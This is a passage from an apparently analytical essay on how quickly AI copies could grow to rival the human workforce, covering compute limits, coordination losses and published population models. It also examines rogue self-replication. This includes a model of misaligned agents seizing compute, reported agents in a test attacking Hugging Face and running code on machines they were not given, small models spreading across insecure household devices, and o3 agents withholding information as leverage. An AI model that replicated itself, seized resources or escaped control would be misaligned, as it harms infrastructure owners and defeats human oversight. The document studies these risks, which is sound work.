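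These are good reasons to think pass-through can rise well above 0.25, and for some tasks above 1. But Anthropic's revenue can grow faster than its number of instances. Some of the money may have come from customers who left other AI companies, which adds nothing to the total number of AI workers. Some came from customers who used many more tokens for each piece of finished work, as the developers studied by He and colleagues did. If Anthropic's compute was growing fourfold a year, like OpenAI's, it had only about 1.8 times as much compute in May as at the end of December, so each chip must have been bringing in almost three times as much money.

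When demand grows faster than hardware, companies raise prices or make customers wait. Better test scores can still determine which models get the scarce chips, so they are more useful for predicting one model's share against a rival's than for predicting the total. The growth rate of the whole AI population can't exceed the limit set by compute and running efficiency:

$$g_A \le \min\left(\frac{\phi\,\sigma}{T},\; g_C + g_E\right)$$

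where $\phi$ now covers every step from the test score to the demand for new instances. Take the doubling on a test every half year again, with hardware and efficiency that together allow 7.5-fold growth a year. A pass-through of 0.25 puts parity 18 years away, and a pass-through of 1 puts it 4.5 years away. Once the pass-through exceeds about 1.45, further increases make no difference, because the hardware can't support parity in less than 3.1 years.

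## Ignoring the cost of coordinating copies

Even if there is enough hardware and customer demand for 500 times as many copies, they may do far less than 500 times as much work, because copies that share a project spend part of their effort coordinating with one another. The 90-minute prediction leaves out this loss, an omission that is harmless only if each copy has its own task.

### How a team loses output

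Messages take effort, and the number of pairs of agents that could exchange them grows faster than the team. Eight agents form 28 pairs, 32 form 496, and 10,000 form about 50 million. If everyone reports to one coordinator, each agent needs only one link, but the coordinator has to read every report. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026), a mathematical theory of AI teams, treats the coordinator's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, as a hard limit on this reading. If the window holds a million tokens and each report has 1,000, one coordinator can handle 1,000 agents. A bigger team needs layers of intermediate coordinators, and each layer loses information when it summarizes reports.

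Agents also duplicate work. If 100 copies each choose at random among 100 approaches to a problem, they will try only about 63 different ones. They can avoid this by telling each other what they are doing, but that takes more messages.

Errors can spread when one agent's wrong answer becomes another's starting point. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that teams whose members worked separately and pooled their results amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a coordinator that checked the results.

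Some steps have to follow one another, however many copies are available. If these steps make up a share $s$ of a project, $N$ copies can finish it at most

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

times as fast as one copy. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. When 5% of the work is sequential, 500 copies are 19 times as fast as one, and no number of copies can be more than 20 times as fast.

Finally, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two copies. Averaging the answers of $N$ copies then reduces random error only as much as averaging

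$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. If $\rho$ is 0.1, 100 copies are worth about 9 independent ones, and even 3.5 billion copies are worth fewer than 10. The shocks in Lo and Zhao's model, which hit every instance at once, are an extreme case of the same problem.

### Output as a power of team size

A simple way to include all these losses is to assume that the output of $N$ copies working together is proportional to $N^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the *coordination exponent*. If $\lambda$ is 1, coordination causes no loss. If it is 0.7, doubling the team raises output by 62%, and a team 500 times as large does 77 times as much work. If it is 0.5, a team 500 times as large does only 22 times as much. A negative $\lambda$ means extra copies reduce the total, and a $\lambda$ above 1 means they help each other.

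The effect on the predicted date depends on whether the team's output pays for its growth. Suppose first that it doesn't, because investors buy the hardware and the number of copies grows at a rate $g$ whatever the copies produce. Output then grows at the rate $\lambda g$, so raising it by a factor of $F$ takes

$$t = \frac{\ln(F)}{\lambda g}$$

The inflation factor is $1/\lambda$, which is about 1.4 for $\lambda = 0.7$ and 2 for $\lambda = 0.5$. The 90 minutes therefore become about two hours in the first case and three in the second. With the more realistic 7.5-fold growth a year, parity moves from 3.1 years to 4.4 and 6.2 years, respectively.

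Now suppose that the copies pay for new copies out of what they earn. Let $n$ be the number of copies divided by the number at the start, and let $g$ be the growth rate at the start. Earnings rise in proportion to $n^{\lambda}$ instead of $n$, so

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = g\,n^{\lambda}$$

Dividing both sides by $n^{\lambda}$ and integrating gives

$$n^{1-\lambda} = 1 + (1-\lambda)\,g\,t$$

The population is no longer growing exponentially. Each copy earns less as the team gets larger, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. The time to reach $F$ times the original number of copies is

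$$t = \frac{F^{1-\lambda} - 1}{(1-\lambda)\,g}$$

A 500-fold increase takes 2.9 times as long as it would under exponential growth if $\lambda$ is 0.7, and 6.9 times as long if $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the initial doubling time is half a year, the increase takes 13 or 31 years, respectively, instead of 4.5.

Even then, the 500-fold larger population isn't doing 500 times as much work. A modeller who wants AI output to match human output has to wait until the number of copies has grown by $F^{1/\lambda}$, which is about 7,200-fold for $\lambda = 0.7$. The table shows how much each version multiplies the original wait for a gap of 500:

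| $\lambda$ | 500 times the output, growth funded from outside | 500 times the copies, growth funded by output | 500 times the output, growth funded by output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.9 | 161 |

The last column assumes that the owners keep adding copies to one team, even when the extra copies achieve almost nothing. In practice they would reorganise the work well before the wait became 161 times as long.

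### Experiments with small teams

A team of agents may beat a single agent just because it uses more compute. To rule this out, Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and total compute. They tested 260 configurations, using six benchmarks, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five ways of organising the work: a single agent, agents working independently, a team with a coordinator, a team of equals, and a mixture of the last two.

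Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. Teams of equals did 9% better at browsing the web. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Extra agents also tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent scored above 45%, because there was little left to gain and coordination still used compute. The 45% threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explains just over a third of the variation in performance.

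Assume that scores measure output and that a single agent with four times the compute would do four times as much. For a team of four, the best result then corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 1.4 and the worst to about 0.1, so no single value could represent both kinds of work.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much performance a pair of agents loses by having to share information. They used 32 puzzles that a single agent could usually solve, and compared one agent that saw the whole puzzle with two copies that each saw half and could exchange messages. The weakest of the 11 models succeeded about half as often in pairs. The strongest models' success rates also fell, but by less.

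The agents in failed pairs often stated facts that neither had seen, didn't ask their partner for missing information, didn't combine the two halves, or accepted an answer without checking it. Adding instructions that addressed all four problems recovered about 38% (±14 points) of the loss, so some of it comes from behavior that developers can change without a better model.

If a pair of agents succeeds half as often as a single agent, doubling the copies halves the output, so $\lambda$ is −1. But one agent could have solved the puzzle alone, so working as a pair had almost no benefit to offset the difficulty of coordinating. The experiment's results therefore don't apply to projects that are too big for one copy.

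Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested larger teams in a game where copies lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of a model start with different pieces of information, 100 in all. Each copy always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A copy can ask others for the pieces it lacks, and a copy that shares a piece keeps it. Every copy is instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Over 20 rounds, a simple program that always asks, shares and submits completed about 204 tasks, compared with 161 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 for OpenAI's o3.

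Identical copies with identical instructions evidently don't always behave as one team. The o3 agents understood the game, since they reached 95% of the program's total when the system answered their requests automatically, but they were reluctant to share. In about 39% of their private notes, they mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. When Yadav and colleagues paid a small bonus for sharing, o3's output nearly tripled.

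Yadav and colleagues then doubled the team to 20 agents. The number of tasks available doubled too, but the 100 pieces of information stayed the same, so each agent held fewer and depended more on the others. The last column below gives the $\lambda$ that each doubling implies.

| Model | Tasks with 10 agents | Tasks with 20 agents | Implied $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 27.0 | 1.19 |
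| o3 | 34.4 | 73.4 | 1.09 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 187.0 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 292.6 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 108.4 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.2 | 121.4 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 203.6 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4 | 81.6 | −0.05 |

Most values are between 0.6 and 0.9. The two above 1 belong to the models that did worst with ten agents. Some figures are also very uncertain. GPT-5-mini's 95% interval runs from about 42 to 109 tasks with ten agents and from about 71 to 172 with 20.

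The paper reports a much larger drop in *pipeline efficiency*, which it defines as the share of tasks that agents submit once they have all the information. For GPT-5-mini, it falls from 95% with ten agents to 30% with 20. But these percentages seem to measure different things. For all eight models, the 20-agent figure equals completed tasks divided by 400, the approximate maximum for a team of that size. The ten-agent figure doesn't equal completed tasks divided by 200. Another table in the paper, on the length of the game, uses that calculation and gives 37.6% for GPT-5-mini with ten agents. Using the same calculation for both team sizes, efficiency fell from about 38% to 30%, which agrees with a $\lambda$ of 0.69.

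In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested teams of 1 to 32 agents on eight web-development tasks. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Wu and colleagues call this the most efficient size, but total token use kept rising as they added agents. If every team produced an equally good application, a single agent would have been the most efficient. The experiment didn't measure how output changed with team size, so it gives no value for $\lambda$.

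### From tens of agents to thousands

A value of $\lambda$ estimated from a small team can be badly wrong for a large one. Suppose 1% of a project is sequential and coordination adds no other delays. By Amdahl's law, going from 10 copies to 20 makes the work 1.83 times as fast, which implies a $\lambda$ of 0.87. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 makes it only 1.05 times as fast, which implies 0.07. An experimenter who tested only the smaller teams would see a modest loss of efficiency and no sign that the speedup was about to level off.

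Liu and colleagues' mathematical model suggests that a small change can also have a sudden effect. In the model, members of a large team send their votes up through layers of managers, each of whom passes on the majority vote. If the messages are accurate enough and the members' errors independent enough, a slight tendency to be right gets stronger at each layer. Below a certain threshold of accuracy and independence, that tendency weakens until the final answer is no better than chance. Liu and colleagues have checked the threshold only in simulations that share the model's assumptions.

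*Agensh* (2026) is one of the few experiments with more than a thousand agents. Its agents are all copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they choose their own subtasks in a shared workspace, without a central coordinator. On five difficult programming tasks with a six-hour limit, one agent passed 19.3% of the tests and 128 agents passed 28.8%. On one task, the pass rate rose from 33.9% with one agent to 55.1% with 1,024.

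If the pass rate measures output, $\lambda$ is about 0.08 in the first comparison and 0.07 in the second. But a pass rate can't exceed 100%, so even a perfect score would have given the 1,024 agents a $\lambda$ of only 0.16. The last few tests may also be much harder than the first, and larger teams can reach a given pass rate sooner. These low values show that adding copies to one fixed task soon brings small returns, but 1,024 copies with more work to do might achieve more than 1.6 times as much as one.

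*Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration* reports that networks of more than a thousand agents can work together effectively, and that irregular networks do better than regular ones. A better network structure could therefore raise $\lambda$ as teams grow, while sequential steps and shared mistakes lower it.

A modeller could reasonably try values of 0.6 to 0.9 for small teams whose work divides well. Using one of these values for all nine doublings to parity would be a guess, because none of these experiments involved anywhere near the 7 million copies at the start.

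### A population that grows faster as it gets larger

Collaboration slows the AI population's growth in the cases discussed so far, but Crawley and Tanaka examine one where it speeds growth up. In their case, misaligned agents take computing resources without permission and use them to run more agents. A larger group may be better at obtaining resources, which would let it grow faster.

The population models count *units*. A unit is an active AI system that has its own model, tools, memory and resource budget and can help add more units. A controller and its internal subagents count as one unit if they act as one system, so a unit can include more than one instance.

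Let $\tau$ be the average length of an attempt to add units, $p$ the probability that it succeeds, $\kappa$ the average number of units that a success adds for each existing one, and $\mu$ the fraction of units lost during an attempt. The expected population follows

$$\tau\,\frac{dN}{dt} = N(\kappa p - \mu)$$

If the units act separately, $p$ does not depend on population size. The population grows exponentially if $p$ is greater than $\mu/\kappa$ and otherwise shrinks or stays level.

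If the units collaborate on a single attempt, $p$ depends on $N$. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching series of choices. Searching one step deeper multiplies the work by a constant factor, and it eliminates a constant fraction of the remaining failures. If the amount of useful work is proportional to $N$, the probability of success is

$$p(N) = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-b}$$

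where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability for a group of known size $N_{\text{ref}}$, and $b$ is the *collaboration gain*. Doubling the group multiplies the probability of failure by $2^{-b}$. Setting $p(N)$ equal to $p_{\text{crit}} = \mu/\kappa$ gives the critical population size:

$$\ln\frac{N_{\text{crit}}}{N_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{1}{b}\,\ln\frac{1 - p_{\text{ref}}}{1 - p_{\text{crit}}}$$

A population below this size shrinks and one above it grows, even though the agents in both are equally capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with Edith Bowen in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

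In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, 16 units have a 10% chance of success but need 20% to make up for their losses. With $b = 0.035$, the critical size is about 463. Someone who tested only 16 units would conclude that the population couldn't sustain itself, although 500 units of the same kind could. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually and test each larger group in a controlled environment.

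Coordination overhead raises the critical size, above which the population grows. If useful work grows as $N^{\lambda}$, the collaboration gain falls from $b$ to $\lambda b$. With $\lambda = 0.72$, the critical size in the example rises from 463 to about 1,700. If work levels off because a shared channel or evaluator becomes overloaded, the population may shrink at every size. If crowding eventually reduces total work, there may also be an upper size limit on growth. In one example, the population grows only at sizes between about 760 and 2,600 units.

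The evidence for $b$ is thin. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, 4 and 16 agents. On a software-security test, they got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how long the agents reasoned. These values would put the critical size in the example from about 1,800 down to 90. The results in *Agensh* correspond to 0.026 for 128 agents and 0.056 for 1,024, also within this range. But none of these tests measured the ability to add units, and Crawley and Tanaka present their fits only as a check on whether the model is consistent with the data.

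OpenAI's results also show that total effort can grow more slowly than the number of agents. On the security test, total tokens grew roughly as $N^{0.54}$, so 16 agents wrote about 4.5 times as much as one. On a web-search test, the exponent was 0.72. But tokens are a poor measure of useful work because some may be redundant.

The model does not include resource scarcity, so $\kappa$, the number of units that a success adds per existing unit, stays constant however large the population becomes. Limited compute would eventually make $\kappa$ fall. Larger populations in the model also lose the same fraction of their units as smaller ones, although they might be easier to detect.

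The equation also gives the average population over many possible histories. When all the units join one attempt, they succeed or fail together, so the average can grow while most populations shrink. In the example above with $\kappa = 1$ and $\mu = 0.2$, a success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8. With a 25% chance of success, the average rises by 5% a round, but the expected logarithm of the population falls, so a typical population declines. A typical population grows only if the chance of success is above 27.5%, which takes about 7,800 units instead of 463. The difference would be much smaller if each attempt changed the population only slightly.

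With the example's parameters and unlimited resources, this kind of collaboration would raise the growth rate by about half as the population goes from 7 million to 3.5 billion units. The population would reach parity in about 19% less time than if the rate had stayed at its starting value. Far above the threshold, $p$ approaches 1 and the growth rate approaches $(\kappa - \mu)/\tau$, so growth becomes exponential again. Collaboration therefore matters most near the critical size, where it determines whether the population grows at all. Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that any existing population is near that size, and they describe their theory as a toy model that isn't meant to give precise predictions.

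### What identical copies save

Human organisations also lose output to meetings, duplicated work and waiting for sequential steps. A model that counts these losses for AIs but not for people would predict parity in useful work too late. If human and AI teams of the same size lost the same share of their output to coordination, the losses would cancel out, so only a difference between those shares would change the predicted date.

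AI copies have some advantages over human employees in coordination. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) points out that many agents can explore in parallel while sharing one long-term memory, which has no exact equivalent in human organisations. Anything one agent adds to that memory can be available to the others immediately. A new copy can also start with the same training and records as existing copies, whereas a new employee has to learn how the company works. The owner can even duplicate an agent halfway through a project, with everything in its context window, so the duplicate needs no briefing.

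These savings might eliminate some of the losses in the small-team experiments. Sun et al. and Yadav et al. gave each copy information that the others couldn't see. Copies with a shared memory would have had less reason to ask for that information and less opportunity to withhold it. But they would still have to find the relevant parts of the memory and fit them into their context windows, and a false entry could mislead all of them at once.

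The largest reported collaboration is the effort to solve the fluid-flow problem that Lo and Zhao cite. OpenAI divided its agents into groups whose members could communicate, and the group that produced the proposed solution had about 10,000 agents running at once. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person.

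This is good evidence that thousands of copies can contribute to one difficult project, but it doesn't give a value for $\lambda$. To calculate one, a modeller would need to know how smaller groups did on the same problem. OpenAI published a curve showing that its success rate on open mathematical problems rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, but Crawley and Tanaka note that the curve doesn't show whether the extra compute came from more agents or from longer reasoning by each one.

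### When copies can work separately

Treating coordination as free is justified when the copies don't have to coordinate. A copy that translates a document for one customer doesn't depend on a copy that answers a question for another, so twice as many copies can serve twice as many customers, and $\lambda$ is 1 as long as there are enough customers.

It is also nearly right when copies work in teams that stay the same size. If a population of $N$ copies is divided into teams of $m$, the total output is proportional to

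$$\frac{N}{m}\,m^{\lambda} = N\,m^{\lambda-1}$$

which grows in direct proportion to $N$. With teams of eight and a $\lambda$ of 0.7, each copy does 54% as much as it would alone. If the starting estimate of worker-equivalents doesn't already allow for this loss, parity takes 0.9 of a doubling longer, however many doublings there are. With half-year doublings, that is a delay of about five months.

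Most human work is divided among millions of separate firms and teams. An owner of AI copies could divide them similarly, and would have little reason to put them all on one project if they achieved more in separate teams. Coordination slows the growth of output only when teams have to grow along with the population, as they might for a research problem that is too hard for a small group or has to be solved quickly.

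## Whether published models make these choices

Anyone who publishes a population model has to say what its parameters stand for, so readers can check published work for the four choices. The ten works compared below include scenarios, economic models and evolutionary theory. Some predict very fast growth, but none does so by using copying time as generation time.

### A million copies on 6% of the chips

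AI 2027 is a scenario of how AI might develop, released by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. Romeo Dean wrote its compute forecast, which ends with about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Dean estimates how much hardware there will be and calculates how many copies fit on it, rather than modeling copies that reproduce. *Counting AGIs* uses the same method, dividing the available compute by the amount one AI needs.

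Dean expects chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and factories to make 1.65 times as many, limited mainly by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that connects it to the processor. Together, these trends increase the world's AI compute about 2.25-fold a year. He also expects the leading company's share to grow 1.5-fold a year, so its own compute grows 3.4-fold. In the last quarter of 2027, he expects it to have 15 million H100-equivalents and use 6% of them, or about a million, to run AI researchers. The hardware forecast has held up so far. Dean projected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that 20 million had been sold and 16 million were in operation.

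The number of copies also depends on how fast each one runs. Dean imagines a specialised chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a model with 10 trillion parameters, whose weights take up 5 terabytes. After he sets some memory aside, 11 terabytes remain for the data the copies store about the text they are processing. He calculates that 440 copies can share the chip and a single set of weights. Each copy then has 25 gigabytes, about a tenth of what its data would take up uncompressed, so the figure is reasonable only if the model compresses that data, as many current models do.

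A company that wants faster copies can spread one set of weights over ten chips and run only ten copies on it. With 1,000 chips, the two extremes are:

| Arrangement | Copies | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 copies per chip | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| 10 copies per ten chips | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Making each copy 30 times as fast reduces the total output by 93%. Dean chooses a point in between, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 tokens a second in the last quarter. These figures are lower than the million copies at 500 words a second in the forecast's summary. The summary describes the end of the year and the other figures are quarterly averages, which can explain only a little of the difference because the number of copies rises by only a fifth between the last two quarters.

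The number of copies doubles every nine months, or grows 2.5-fold a year. It grows more slowly than the company's compute because Dean uses some of the new hardware to make the copies faster. A million copies that think 50 times as fast as people, day and night, would have as much thinking time as 150 million people working eight-hour days, or about 4% of the human workforce. Dean gives the copies at most 6% of the compute because a larger share would leave the company with plenty of researchers but too little compute for their experiments.

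He makes no deduction from the count for coordination. But he expects the 300,000 copies of early 2027 to speed up AI research only fourfold. Suppose the company has 1,000 human researchers and each copy does as much as 20 of them. The amount of research labour then rises about 6,000-fold, and a fourfold speed-up corresponds to a coordination exponent of

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(4)}{\ln(6{,}000)} \approx 0.16$$

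This is a heavy discount, though much of it is probably because compute for experiments is short and these copies are superhuman only at coding. By the last quarter, the number of copies has doubled while the speed-up has risen from 4-fold to 2,000-fold, so almost all of the increase in speed-up has to come from the AIs getting smarter.

This forecast uses benchmarks differently from the 90-minute prediction. They help estimate when AI will gain an ability, and the hardware determines how many copies can then use it. In a later update, the AI Futures Project calls METR's time horizons the best single piece of evidence for predicting when AI will automate coding.

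### Rogue copies that have to pay rent

A population that reproduces without its owners' help is closer to the biological case. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes such a population in a scenario that branches off from AI 2027 in mid-2026. Somebody releases the weights of a capable model, and people launch copies in the cloud with some cryptocurrency and instructions to multiply. There are about 100,000 of these "rogue" AIs by November 2026, a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027.

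If "early 2027" means April and "mid-2027" means July, the growth rates are

$$\frac{\ln(10)}{5/12} \approx 5.5 \text{ per year} \qquad\text{and then}\qquad \frac{\ln(1.7)}{3/12} \approx 2.1 \text{ per year}$$

The population doubles every six or seven weeks at first and every four months after that. If "early 2027" means February, the doubling time goes from about four weeks to more than six months. Growth slows sharply either way, and even the shortest doubling time is about 4,000 times longer than ten minutes.

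Money limits the rogue AIs' growth. About 70% of them focus on earning money, and Ånestrand expects this type to dominate because it starts with the most resources and spends most of its earnings on more compute. Some of the earnings go to the people who launched the AIs, which slows growth. Governments also shut down the most harmful instances and require cloud companies to check customers' identities.

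The tenfold increase comes after thieves leak Agent-2, a much better model that quickly replaces most of the earlier rogue AIs. But Agent-2 is very large, and Ånestrand wrote in reply to a reader that its size would limit the population to a few million instances.

Dean's figures suggest that even a million rogue AIs could be difficult to run. He expects frontier models of early 2027 to have about 10 trillion parameters, which would fill the memory of about 56 H100s. A million AIs with separate weights would therefore need 56 million H100s, more than the 40 million H100-equivalents he forecasts for the entire world at the end of 2026. The rogue AIs would have to share weights, as the 440 copies on Dean's chip do, or run a smaller version of the model.

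The scenario's first wave should already have begun, but the incidents that companies and researchers had reported by early October 2026 were different. In July, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, they earned nothing, held no funds and bought no compute. They ran code on machines that nobody had given them, but other people were paying for all of those machines, and OpenAI began shutting the agents down on 19 July. Researchers later found a fleet of agents on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud service, trying to get past a map website's protections. According to Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*, Tencent traced them to tests of other companies' models.

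The researchers who found that fleet suspect there are more, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that no self-supporting population exists. Still, the largest known group was about 1% of the size the scenario predicts for November, and it couldn't have paid for its own survival.

Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports Anthropic's prediction that small models could soon spread among poorly protected household devices, such as TV boxes and smart ovens, and that their number would at first double in roughly a day. In Anthropic's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When copies read their predecessors' notes, their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation.

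At one doubling a day, a single replicator would have more than 100,000 descendants after 17 days. Growth this fast is plausible because the replicators would run on hardware that other people have already bought, just as a company can quickly fill an idle data centre. It would last until the replicators ran out of devices they could break into. A small model on a TV box would also do far less work than one human worker, so the number of replicators would be a poor guide to how soon AIs could match the human workforce.

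### Machines that cost what they earn

Economists usually let demand decide how many machines there are. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built a growth model on this idea around the turn of the century. Output $Y$ depends on general technology $A$, labour $L$, ordinary computers $M$ and all other capital $K$:

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha} K^{\beta} M^{\gamma}$$

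In this equation $\alpha$ is an exponent for labour, unrelated to the competition coefficient. Labour is the number of human workers plus the number of machines intelligent enough to do the same work. Each machine costs $P$, the price of a computer. Investors will buy one only if its yearly wage $w$ covers the interest on that price and the value it loses as newer computers get cheaper:

$$w = (I + \delta)\,P$$

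where $I$ is the interest rate and $\delta$ is the rate at which computer prices fall. In Hanson's example, prices halve every two years, so $\delta$ is 0.35. If the interest rate is 10%, a machine that costs \$100,000 has to earn \$45,000 a year.

While human wages are below the level in the formula, nobody buys intelligent machines, and wages rise with the economy. Once wages reach that level, investors add machines until wages can't rise any further. After that, people and machines earn the same wage, which halves every two years along with the price of computers.

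The model can also be used to calculate the number of machines. Wages are proportional to output per worker, so the labour supply grows at the growth rate of output plus the rate at which wages fall. In Hanson's example, output grows at 45% a year, ten times as fast as before, and wages fall at a rate of 0.35 a year. The total number of workers, human and machine, grows at a rate of about $0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80$ a year, which multiplies it by about 2.2 each year. If the economy switched immediately to these growth rates, there would be as many machines as human workers about 11 months after investors bought the first machine.

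Hanson's very fast figure of eleven months depends on his assumption that the economy can produce any kind of capital instantly and put it to use at once, not on copying time. Compute still costs money in his model, at a price of $P$ per machine, but nobody has to wait for a chip factory to make the machines. Adding that wait would give a later date. He also considers a more gradual version, in which machines take over one type of job after another depending on how large the human advantage is. In one example, they go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years.

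The machines' advantage comes from lower cost rather than better work. Hanson's model doesn't explicitly include coordination losses, but it does have diminishing returns. The exponents in his example add up to 0.77, so doubling all the inputs raises output by only 71%. For the economy as a whole, this has the same effect as a coordination exponent of 0.77, although Hanson includes diminishing returns to keep growth steady and doesn't derive them from how teams work.

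In Hanson's model, machines can also outnumber people without taking all their jobs. In the basic version, people work the same share of their time however many machines there are, and competition from machines lowers their pay. Wages might fall below what a person needs to live on, but people who owned a constant share of the capital could still become rich. If customers would pay extra for services from a human, human wages could keep rising.

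Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* (2016) applies similar economics to "ems", computer simulations of particular human brains. Since anyone with the hardware can copy an em, competition drives wages down to roughly the cost of running one. Hanson guesses that such an economy might double about once a month, because its factories could quickly build more factories and computers. At that rate, a 500-fold gap would close in about nine months.

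Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom come closest to the informal claim about reproduction in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). They argue that digital minds could outnumber humans in a relatively short time because software is so easy to copy, but only if enough hardware is available. They think manufacturers could supply that hardware quickly as long as the minds' work paid for it. Growth therefore has the same limit as in the formula for growth from reinvested earnings, and Shulman and Bostrom don't use that limit to calculate when digital minds would outnumber humans.

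### Selection without a calendar

Hendrycks's argument concerns which AIs spread, and an economic model of that question does not need a growth rate in years. In Ely and Szentes (2024), *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a machine consists of hardware and the software that runs it. The software determines how much of the machine's output becomes new hardware and how much becomes goods for people. Each new piece of hardware gets a copy of its parent machine's software. Firms divide a fixed supply of electricity among the machines.

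A machine that makes exactly one replacement keeps the population steady and leaves the rest of its output for people. A software error could create a machine that makes 1.01 replacements. If firms can't tell the two types apart, they give both the same amount of electricity, and the new type grows 1% relative to the old one in every round of production. If it starts a millionth as common, it becomes equally common after about 1,400 rounds. Ely and Szentes don't say how long a round lasts, but it includes making the new hardware.

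The result can be disastrous for people even if the number of machines doesn't grow much. For example, suppose $H$ units of hardware produce $4H/(1+H)$ units of output with the available electricity. People do best with one unit of hardware, which produces two units of output, one to replace the hardware and one for people to consume. If the machines put all output into hardware, their number rises from one to three. Those three units produce three units of output, all of which is needed to replace them, so people get nothing.

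Markets can prevent this if buyers understand the software perfectly. The price of machines that make too many copies then falls, so firms have little reason to give them electricity, and the machines die out. But if buyers have only a noisy signal of what a machine produces, a very small deviation is hard to detect. Ely and Szentes show that as the deviation gets smaller, the market's penalty shrinks much faster than the reproductive advantage. Unless the signal is perfect, the only stable outcome is that people consume nothing.

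This conclusion depends on how little people can do in the model. They can set prices and cut off a machine's electricity, but they can't rewrite its software. Boudry and Friederich's comparison with animal breeding suggests that real developers would intervene more directly, by retraining a model or withdrawing it. It's also uncertain whether the less cooperative AIs would have an advantage. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* simulates competition between cooperative and uncooperative AIs and treats Hendrycks's claim as an open question. Its central estimate gives neither group an advantage, with a wide range on both sides.

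### The ten works compared

The table includes these six treatments and the four formal or quantitative ones from earlier sections:

| Work | What sets the growth rate | Whether compute is limited | Where the AI advantage comes from | Whether coordination costs anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, compute forecast | Chip supply and the company's share of it | Yes | Better models, which also run faster | Not in the count, but research speeds up far less than the count |
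| Ånestrand | Earnings that pay for compute, less shutdowns | Yes | Income, and better leaked models | Not in the count |
| Hanson, growth model | Demand for labour and falling computer prices | It has a price but no production delay | Lower cost for the same work | No separate cost, but returns diminish |
| Hanson, *The Age of Em* | How fast factories can reproduce themselves | Yes | Low cost of running an em | Not part of the growth estimate |
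| Shulman and Bostrom | Hardware that the minds' work can pay for | Yes | Ease of copying, once hardware exists | Not part of the argument |
| Ely and Szentes | Copies per round of production | Yes, by electricity | Putting more output into new machines | No |
| Lo and Zhao | Training and deployment cycles | Each instance needs a fixed amount | Saving on help to humans, or being restored after shocks | No, but shocks hit all copies at once |
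| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Growth in hardware and efficiency | Yes | Falling price of a given ability | Not in the count |
| Harris | Compute that people give to successors | Yes, people allot it | Whatever people reward, including deception | No, the AIs don't communicate |
| Crawley and Tanaka | Length and success of attempts to add units | Units must obtain it, but it never runs out | Collaboration | Yes |

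None of the ten models uses copying time as generation time or converts a test score directly into a growth rate. None treats compute as entirely free, although Hanson's growth model and Crawley and Tanaka's theory come closest, and the assumption is explicit in both. Coordination is the exception, because only Crawley and Tanaka include an adjustable penalty for it, although Dean's modest research speed-up allows for something similar.

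Most of the other works leave out coordination because they count copies or examine which type of AI spreads, and neither requires a coordination exponent. The error arises only when somebody assumes that the counted copies, such as the million in AI 2027, achieve as much working together as they would on a million separate tasks.

The other three choices therefore appear mainly in informal arguments. Ten works are too few to show that no published model makes them, but they are plausibly rare in models. To write an equation for growth, a modeller has to choose a unit of time and decide what each new copy requires, while someone arguing informally can skip both steps. Hanson, for example, needed a price for each machine before he could calculate a wage.

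## How much each choice changes the predicted date

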